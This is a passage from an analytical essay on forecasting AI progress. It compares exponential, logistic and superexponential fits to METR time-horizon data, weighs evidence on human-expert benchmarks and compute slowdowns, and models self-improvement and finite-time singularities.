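More data may not distinguish these two curves soon, either, because they stay within a factor of about 1.5 of each other for three years after Opus 4.6. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's recent measurements. Other superexponentials curve upward much faster, including the one in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project. Superexponentials range from a gentle bend to a finite-time singularity, so data that fit one of them lend little support to the others.

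### Why one logistic fit found a plateau

The logistic in the table never levels off because a logistic curve can only bend downwards on a log scale, and these points bend upwards. The closest fit is therefore a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, which is an exponential. METR prefers an exponential for a related reason. When a logistic is fitted to its left side alone, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

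In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's old data and found that growth had already passed its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error of their curve was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The difference arises because they minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. A 30% miss on the 173-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 52 minutes, while a 30% miss on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes is under two. After squaring, the newer model's error counts about a thousand times as much. Their curve is therefore fitted almost entirely to the last few models, whose horizons in minutes were rising roughly linearly.

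Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two errors is unfair, because each side optimised something different and nobody tested either curve on new data. Later models now allow such a test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best horizons around the inflection point in June 2025 were between one and a half and two hours, so the ceiling should be roughly three to four hours. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon starts at five hours. Even allowing for the change of tasks, a plateau at three to four hours looks wrong. A higher plateau remains possible, but the present data are not enough to locate it.

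### Choosing a window after seeing the data

A doubling time fitted to only the latest models is very sensitive to noise. The four models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 give a doubling time of 127 days, but moving Opus 4.5 alone from the top to the bottom of its interval changes that from 86 days to 201. In the fit to all eight models since GPT-4, the same move changes it only from 120 days to 131. Moving one model alone exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the models' results together. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models improved during 2025.

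Choosing where the window starts adds bias as well as noise. Someone who tries many starting dates and reports the most dramatic result will find an acceleration even in a steady trend, since some model will always be above the line by chance. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, moving the break from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raises the estimated speed-up from 1.86 times to 4.28 times, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

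Counting the break date as a fitted number, as in the table of curves, corrects for only part of this. It is better to name the break first and then test it on later models. Kwa and colleagues called for a formal test of whether the slope had changed in 2024, and the models METR has measured since then have continued at the faster rate. This makes the 2024 break much more credible than one found by looking at the latest release.

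### The same break on Epoch's index

The ECI offers a check that doesn't depend on METR's long tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that growth in the best public score sped up by about 90% after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The fit to ten time horizons above has its break in May 2024. The two scales share many models and overlap partly in what they test, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but the break clearly isn't specific to METR's tasks.

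Growth in the ECI then held steady. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimates growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's scores rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of 16 points a year. If the doubling time had kept shrinking, the rate should be well above 15 by now.

This favours a break over a superexponential for the period up to late 2026. It is better evidence than the horizons because the ECI still has useful measurements of the newest models. The recent horizons are compatible with that conclusion. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's faster trend at 50% success and on it or slightly below at 80%.

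### Reasoning models as a cause

The leading candidate for the cause of a one-time change in speed is the introduction of reasoning models, which are language models trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

A new technique can raise the growth rate even if AIs do none of the research. Ge and colleagues treat an AI's horizon as the underlying model's ability multiplied by a gain from reasoning, so the growth rates of the two add. If better underlying models and improvements in reasoning would each double the horizon every 200 days on their own, together they double it every 100 days. Once reasoning stops improving, the doubling time goes back to 200 days, and if the underlying models also stop improving, growth stops.

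*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 figures, predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of the computing budget, but once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. By the time of the predicted slowdown, two years of doublings every 3.5 months would have made horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend.

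Ge and colleagues' model with separate terms for the two technologies puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and predicts a plateau afterward unless there is another breakthrough. Epoch's index shows no slowdown so far, but there have been only a few months in which one could have appeared.

o1-preview came out about five months after Epoch's break, which is slightly late for this explanation. But neither scale is precise enough to date the break to within five months. Moving it to September 2024 in the fit to ten models raises the typical error only from a factor of 1.34 to 1.43. Self-improvement fits the timing much less well. The best models of spring 2024 had horizons of around five minutes, and AIs that weak seem unlikely to have nearly doubled the speed of the research that produced their successors.

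## Placing human experts on the same scale

A fitted trend gives a date only after the forecaster has chosen a level for it to cross. A 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI fails half the time. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, but this does not show that the AI equals an expert over two days of work, because the calculation never compares its success rate with a person's. To compare the AI with experts, a forecaster has to decide how often the AI must succeed, which expert it must match, how much each may spend, and how clearly specified the work is.

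### Four choices behind "expert level"

In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work that people have to rely on. Raising the rate to 80% cuts Mythos Preview's horizon substantially, to about 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Marcus points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

The success rate an AI needs depends on how easily someone can spot its failures. Suppose a task takes an expert 16 hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes two. If the expert redoes whatever the AI gets wrong, delegating the task takes an average of 2 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 hours of human work at 50% success, and 5.2 hours at 80%. An AI that fails half the time therefore still saves six hours. If the only way to check the result is to do the work again, delegating saves nothing. Tests make many software failures easy to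 spot, but a wrong conclusion from an experiment can go unnoticed for months.

METR bases its task lengths only on successful human attempts, so they don't reflect how often people fail. A 16-hour task is one that took 16 hours for the people who completed it. An expert picked at random might well have run out of time or given up, so an AI with a 50% success rate could be closer to that expert than it looks.

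The choice of person matters even more. METR mostly timed skilled people who were new to the code. Naam cites an estimate that someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster, so a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take that person less than two. A company deciding whether to hire a contractor should compare the AI with the newcomer. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant comparison is with researchers at AI companies, who know their own code very well.

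| What the AI has to match | Mythos Preview's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% success, lengths timed on people new to the code | At least 16 hours |
| 80% success, same people | About 4 hours |
| 80% success, lengths for a colleague ten times faster | About 24 minutes |

All three rows describe the same AI, yet the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings. That is 22 months of progress at the 126-day doubling time fitted earlier.

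Some definitions of expert level don't use human working time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a cybersecurity task as expert-level if it typically requires at least ten years of experience. AI models started completing such tasks in 2025. However, a model can complete some of these tasks without being as reliable at them as an expert.

The clarity of the work is the hardest of the four to quantify. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. Second Thoughts notes that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend looked similar for the more and less messy tasks, but that comparison covers only the lower half of the scale. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done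 well.

Even in ordinary programming, code that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. One of METR's *Notes* (2026) is about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing code written by recent AI agents.

A claim that leaves these choices open can be true but uninformative. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate. In OpenAI's later measurements, agents working alone completed only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

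### What more time and more money buy

Budgets matter because people and AIs benefit differently from larger ones. The classic evidence is METR's RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. Each problem has a continuous score, with 0 for the starting solution and 1 for a strong reference solution. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

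The researchers gave the AIs the same total time as the people and let them split it into several independent attempts. Only the best attempt counted.

| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts narrowly beat the best AI agent |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

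The AIs of 2024 did better than experts when both had two hours and worse when both had eight, with a crossover somewhere in between. AIs write and test code quickly, so they find the easy improvements first. People spend much of their first two hours reading the problem, which helps them later. An AI's repeated short attempts can't build on each other in the same way. The crossover also depends on the researchers' choice to match hours rather than cost, since an hour of AI work and an hour of an expert's time cost very different amounts.

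METR's expenditure horizon deals with this by measuring the crossover in dollars. For the NanoGPT speedrun contest, METR estimated that each 1% gain took $2,500 of labour. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and on an AI's estimates of the effort behind each record. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, both methods gave about 16 hours of work, which METR priced at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

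Each run started from a record set in March 2026, and the AIs could spend up to $10,000 on it. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's rate, people would gain about 4% for the same money. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AIs' ideas were usable in principle, but he described most of them as parameter adjustments. As in RE-Bench, the AIs found some easy gains and then fell behind.

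METR calls its $2,500 figure very uncertain, and it did not test the stronger models that companies released over the summer. It also tested AIs only on their own, while most AI research now involves people and AIs working together. A researcher who knew when to use the AI and when to ignore it should do better than either alone at any budget. But no one has measured this yet, and METR's earlier experiments included cases where a person did worse with an AI than alone.

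### Does the horizon have to become infinite?

There is an argument that the horizon's doubling time must eventually shrink even if AI never helps with AI research. Suppose some future AI is at least as good as people at tasks of every length. Then people don't overtake it at any length, so its horizon is infinite. A quantity that doubles at a fixed interval is always finite, so if such an AI is possible, growth in the horizon must at some stage become superexponential.

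The crossovers above show how this could happen. Suppose a person with a budget of B hours produces B^0.5 units of useful work, and an AI with the same budget produces 2 × B^a. In the first hour, the AI produces twice as much as the person. If a is below 0.5, the AI's output grows by a smaller proportion than the person's as the budget increases, and the person eventually catches up, at B = 2^(1/(0.5 − a)).

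| AI's exponent, a | Budget at which the person catches up |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 hours |
| 0.375 | 256 hours |
| 0.4375 | 65,536 hours |
| 0.5 | Never |

Each row halves the remaining difference between the exponents, which squares the crossover. If a rises at a steady rate, the crossover becomes infinite on a definite date, and the formula doesn't depend on who does the research. Yet the AI in the last row produces twice as much as one person at every budget, which is useful but far from unlimited. The infinity comes from measuring the AI by its crossover with people, which no longer exists once the exponents are equal.

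METR's time horizon differs because it depends on a fixed success rate, not on whether people do better. If skilled people succeed at half of all 1,000-hour projects, an AI that matches them exactly has a horizon of 1,000 hours, which exponential growth can reach. An infinite horizon would require the AI to succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length, which no person does.

In his essay on half-lives, Ord proposes that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each stretch of a task, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by one horizon. Suppose a long task is a chain of one-hour steps and the AI gets each step right with probability q. Its chance of finishing n steps is q^n. This falls to one half after 6.6 hours if q is 90%, and after 13.5 hours if q is 95%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. An AI whose error rate halves at regular intervals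 therefore has a fixed doubling time, and its horizon stays finite as long as it makes any uncorrected errors.

If long tasks are only short skills chained together, that supports the fixed-doubling model, although people often use the idea to defend the argument for superexponential growth. Superexponential growth needs something more, such as an AI that gets better at noticing and repairing its own mistakes. Ord observed that people's success in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant chance of failure would imply, and he suggested that people may be better at recovering from errors. An AI that learned to do the same would gain more on long tasks than on short ones.

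Todd argues roughly that the planning and error-correction an AI needs for a task of several weeks should also be enough for one of several months. A reader of his post replied that this isn't true of people, since a junior developer may reliably finish features that take weeks yet be nowhere near able to plan and guide a project of a million lines of code.

The comparison is imperfect because a junior developer lacks years of knowledge that an AI may already have from its training. But it points to the weak premise, since long projects require decisions whose consequences show up months later, and short tasks give little practice in making them. METR's November 2026 results, in which models did worse on tasks that called for judgement, fit the reader's view better than Todd's. If longer tasks keep requiring new skills, the doubling time could even lengthen.

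Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when the bend begins, and a forecaster may never need the bend. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is 12.7 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At 126 days each, those doublings take less than four and a half years. Horizons in the fixed-doubling model never become infinite, but they do exceed the length of any task that one person could complete. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust very long horizons as a scale, but it does little to support forecasting an acceleration in the next few years.

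### Measured success in real research work

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published data on how often its agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. An AI classifier judges the outcome, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. The November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), has these figures for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
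|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents' success rates also varied widely by type of work: 79% for jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code to run finished models for users. Watching a training run can take a person hours without being difficult, so human time is a poor guide to difficulty here.

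Google has released similar data for a single period. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research while people remain involved. Before the model's release, unnamed people with direct access told Bloomberg that it performed worse when employees used it than it did on benchmarks (*Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*). Google disputed this, and one employee said the model handled messy coding tasks without trouble.

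Naam converts both companies' data into 80% time horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart using ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, and the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. He praises METR and the AI Futures Project for working honestly without such data, and says forecasters should now use it.

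If OpenAI's time estimates refer to researchers who know the code, the tenfold difference between them and METR's newcomers could account for most of the gap in level. That would leave gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1 times, or roughly two doublings, which messier work could easily explain. The comparison also uses horizons that nobody has measured. Mythos Preview's 4 hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. METR's chart and OpenAI's data could therefore both be accurate. This doesn't refute Naam, because someone forecasting self-improvement needs to know how AI performs for the researchers who build it.

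Slower growth would be stronger evidence against the fixed-doubling model than a gap in level. One can roughly check for slower growth by putting OpenAI's success rates into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
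| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

Growth is as slow as Naam says when measured at 80% success, but only a little slower than METR's recent trend at 50%. The two rates differ because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which makes the fitted curve flatter. In this calculation, OpenAI's agents became much better at difficult work but not much more reliable at easy work.

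The 50% figures are more reliable, since by October the success rates were close to 50% at the task lengths OpenAI reports. The 80% figures extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, and small changes in the success rates alter them a lot. If success on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would come out at 36 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done worse. The fit is too imprecise to establish how fast the 80% horizon is growing. Naam's 16 minutes matches the table partly by luck, since only his figure includes an adjustment.

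Changes in what researchers delegate are another complication. Researchers who trust their agents more may hand over harder work, which would hide part of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. However, those users are outside OpenAI. OpenAI's success rates also already separate tasks by length, so harder work would hide improvement only if tasks of similar length had become harder. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may instead account for some of the gain.

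An AI can also be more useful than an expert without matching the expert's abilities. In an internal OpenAI poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. They are a small group judging their own company's product. Still, they could reasonably prefer the model even if it failed at more than half of three-hour tasks, because agents are fast and a researcher can run several at once and discard the failures. Staff uplift can therefore become large well before any horizon reaches expert level, including the level that the AI Futures Project requires of an automated coder.

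The fixed-doubling forecast depends on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant. If it stays at 33-fold, or about five doublings, the time horizon in real research would trail the benchmark estimates by about 21 months and grow at the same rate. If the 80% horizon in real work doubles only every 19 months, the delay grows every year, and a date taken from METR's chart is a poor guide to when AI can do research unaided. OpenAI could help settle this by running every new model on a fixed sample of its researchers' past tasks.

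## Projecting a fixed doubling time to a date

Once a forecaster has chosen a current level, a doubling time T and a target, the date follows from one formula:

date = start + T × log2(target / current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current level and the target. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Suppose the target is a work-month, or 167 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months.

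1. The target is 167 / 12 = 13.9 times the current level.
2. That is log2(13.9), or 3.8 doublings.
3. At four months each, they take 15 months.
4. The horizon reaches a work-month in May 2027.

A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. The table gives both dates for METR's doubling time since 2024, for a round figure of four months (close to the fits since 2023), and for Kwa and colleagues' original estimate of 207 days.

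| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, gives a projected range of 2027 to 2031 for month-long tasks. All three work-month dates in the table are in the first half of that range.

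Progress over the next seven months allows a first check of the formula. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on METR's November update, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks of about a work week, or 40 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February, the formula predicts 62 hours for September at 89 days per doubling, 40 hours at four months, and 24 hours at 207 days. The result matches the four-month forecast but gives it only limited support, because METR had changed its tasks and the interval around Opus 4.6's starting level (5 to 66 hours) contains all three predictions.

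### Which input moves the date most

If the true current level is half the measured one, every projected date moves later by one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the doubling time shifts distant dates more than near ones, because each doubling repeats it.

| Change | Effect on the work-month date | Effect on the work-year date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 207 days instead of 89 | 15 months later | 29 months later |
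| Opus 4.6 at 5 hours instead of 66 | 15 months later | 15 months later |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 14 months later | 14 months later |
| Task lengths for a colleague ten times faster | 13 months later | 13 months later |

The last three rows assume four months per doubling. For a work-month, all four changes matter about equally. For a work-year, changing the doubling time matters about twice as much as any of the other changes.

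The 80% row starts from a horizon of about one hour, which is Todd's figure for Opus 4.6. A work-month is then 7.4 doublings away, so at four months per doubling, the horizon reaches it in July 2028 instead of May 2027. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier, slower growth after OpenAI's o3. If that means 207 days per doubling, the date is April 2030.

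A forecaster also has to choose whether to start from the latest model or the fitted line. Opus 4.6 was above the line, which passes through about 8 hours in February 2026, so starting from the line makes every date about ten weeks later. The line is usually the safer choice, because a company can produce an unusually good model by spending heavily on it. Todd suspects Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, whose price suggests it is about five times larger than its predecessor. A jump of that size produces progress early that would otherwise have come later, and Anthropic could not keep repeating it.

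### Why the interval has been steady

The formula doesn't explain why T should stay constant. The usual explanation is that AI companies have increased their inputs exponentially. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, collects growth rates for the main inputs. The figure for staff comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which took it from Epoch AI.

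| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5 times |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 4 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 6 times |
| Staff at OpenAI | 1.6 times |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its growth has roughly matched the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in computing power per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Multiplying it by training compute gives effective compute, which has therefore grown by a factor of 12 to 24 a year. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious factor of 10 and warn that errors in the separate rates compound.

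Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.454. Each doubling of the horizon therefore requires 2^(1/0.454), or 4.6, times as much effective compute as the last. At a growth rate of 12 to 24 times a year, effective compute takes 175 to 224 days to grow that much, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days. The doubling time stays constant only because companies and their suppliers keep multiplying the resources they put in.

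### A forecast with a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues asked what happens to the time horizon if compute stops growing so fast. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute a company uses for experiments. F is a function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, more experiments speed up algorithmic progress. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

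Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the power of 0.454. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. Halve one and the other halves too.

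Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that estimate and the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, the formula gives the following doubling times.

| Growth in compute | Algorithmic progress | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | Depends on compute | 206 days |
| 2 times a year (half the growth rate) | Depends on compute | 413 days |
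| 1.5 times a year (spending stops growing) | Depends on compute | 705 days |
| 1.5 times a year (spending stops growing) | Continues at 3 times a year regardless | 371 days |

The 206-day doubling time in the top row almost exactly matches the historical trend, but this is partly luck, since the inputs are uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate of algorithmic progress is 3.5 times a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37. The bottom two rows differ only in whether better algorithms require more experimental compute, and assuming they do makes the doubling time nearly twice as long.

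To test the first equation, the researchers used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so log horizon plotted against log compute should give a straight line, with the same slope in both families. Llama's horizons came from METR's tasks, and the researchers inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for models trained on more or less data than was efficient for their size. The line flattened slightly at the top. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems fair because they tested only two families and all the models are well below the frontier.

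For the forecast, they reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. Compute in those projections grows at about its old rate until roughly 2028, then slows. As a result, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches it seven years later than the simple trend implies. The 80% horizon is delayed more because it is further behind, so more of its doublings fall after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays grow, and week-long tasks at 50% success arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies, instead of two.

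The delay depends heavily on how capable AI is when the slowdown begins. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and its growth rate halves at the start of 2028.

| Doubling time until 2028 | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027, no delay | November 2027, no delay |
| 4 months | May 2027, no delay | February 2029, 7 months late |
| 207 days | July 2028, 3 months late | July 2032, 27 months late |

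Whitfill and colleagues found long delays partly because they started by assuming a seven-month doubling time. If Faisal's report on Astra is right, AI has already improved faster than that. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon in February 2025, a trend that doubles every 207 days would not reach 40 hours until March 2028, about 18 months after Astra's release.

This also casts doubt on the strict proportionality between compute and horizon. In their formula, a four-month doubling time requires compute to grow about tenfold a year, more than twice the rate that Genewein and colleagues give. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that capabilities depend less on total compute than people had thought, because companies can find new methods, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, that produce large gains with a small share of their compute. Proportionality could still return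 once these gains run out, and the forecast's slope would then be roughly right even though its starting point was wrong.

### Limits from chips, power and money

OpenAI's projections are only one guess about future compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a more general reason to expect a slowdown, which is that larger projects take longer to build.

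| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

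Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of lead time. Epoch AI expects these delays to accumulate because investors, who don't know what the returns will be, will pay for one increase at a time, deciding on the next after they see what the resulting AI earns. In theory, a company could instead order a thousand times as much compute at once and wait only once. When Epoch AI wrote in 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035.

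A determined company can shorten lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas projects of that size typically take one to two years. When growth in total compute slows, companies can also delay the effect on new models by using a larger share of their compute for training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

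The argument about cautious investors has weakened since then. Todd estimates that revenue at frontier AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualised 8 in early 2026, so investors who were waiting for returns have now seen some. But the price of renting compute, which had been falling about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Buyers have more money and the price has still risen, so the shortage is in chips and data centres. Extra spending therefore buys less compute than it used to, and it cannot shorten the wait for a factory by much.

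### Trusting a line without its causes

The simple trend has two fitted numbers, a level and a slope, and anyone can check both against published results. A forecast built on causes depends on more estimates. Whitfill and colleagues needed the returns to training compute, the returns to experiments and a company's future budget, and an error in any of these shifts the forecast date.

Smooth growth is also more plausible than it may seem for a field known for breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues note that most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from many small improvements, so one failed idea makes little difference to the total. Computing power per dollar has risen at roughly the same rate for six decades, while engineers replaced one technology after another. A forecaster who predicted a halt each time a technology neared its limits would have done worse than one who knew nothing about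 chips and simply extended the past trend.

The recent record also slightly favours extrapolating a fixed doubling time over forecasting from causal arguments. *METR Time Horizons* gave a sensible causal argument for a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, but according to Faisal, the doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026. The prediction could still come true in 2027, and extrapolation has a mixed record too, because the seven-month trend did not predict the faster growth that began in 2024.

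Extrapolating from past results assumes that the causes of the trend will persist, and the causes of the present trend may be fairly narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The four-month doubling time may therefore be specific to one training method and the work that suits it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, but objects to people treating the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

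Long lead times make the near future easier to predict. Large data centres take two or three years to build, so companies must already have ordered much of the compute they will use through 2027 and into 2028. Reaching a work-month in May 2027 therefore depends mostly on inputs already on the way, whereas reaching a work-year in 2030 depends on investment decisions nobody has made yet. Forecasters who give the 2030 date should say how much growth in compute they are assuming.

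Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute alone limits algorithmic progress, so the model leaves out researchers. They also tried a version that includes researchers, in which halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version counts only human researchers, whose number grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. If AIs did a substantial part of the research, research labour would grow with AI capability, and forecasters could no longer treat the doubling time T as a constant estimated from past data.

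## Modelling the self-improvement loop

To let AI speed up its own development, a forecaster can make the rate of progress depend on the level AI has already reached:

dA/dt = k × A^p

In the model dA/dt = kA^p, A is some measure of AI capability, k sets the overall speed, and p is the growth exponent. Once A has doubled, the next doubling has twice as far to go, but progress is 2^p times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long. The doubling time is therefore fixed when p = 1, shrinks when p is above 1, and grows when p is below 1.

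The table starts each case with a doubling of four months. All times are in months.

| Growth exponent p | Each doubling takes | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Ten doublings in total | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times the last | 7.0 | 13.9 | 81 | Never |
| 1 | The same | 4 | 4 | 40 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the last | 2.3 | 1.1 | 23 | 31 |
| 2 | Half the last | 0.25 | 0.008 | 8 | 8 |

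If p is above 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time, equal to the first interval divided by 1 − 2^(1−p). At p = 1.2, with a first interval of 4 months, the total is 4 / 0.129, or about 31 months. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, but the first doubling is shorter than his.

An exponent only slightly above 1 is enough to produce a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for exponents closer and closer to 1 and found that the singularity moves further into the future but never disappears. At p = 1.01, it is 48 years away, and the first ten doublings take 39 months, compared with 40 at p = 1. Over those ten doublings, data as noisy as METR's could not distinguish this growth from exponential growth, which never reaches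 a singularity.

### What a finite-time singularity claims

For p = 1.2, the equation's solution is the hyperbolic curve A(t) = A0 / (1 − t/30.9)^5, with t in months. Nine-tenths of the way to the singularity, after about 28 months, A is 100,000 times its starting level, whereas with a fixed doubling time of four months it would have risen about 120-fold. A forecaster who uses the model claims that it describes some stretch of those 28 months better than an exponential does. If growth follows the model until month 29 and then stops because something runs out, the model will still have been far more accurate than the exponential.

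*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes growth economists who reject any equation that reaches infinity in finite time. They also reject exponents below 1, because running those equations backwards gives zero knowledge at a finite date in the past. That leaves only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth. Sandberg replies that nobody has reason to expect such an abstract model to hold for all time. A curve can fit the present and the near future well and fail later, and a singularity in the model is a sign that some abrupt change has to happen before that point.

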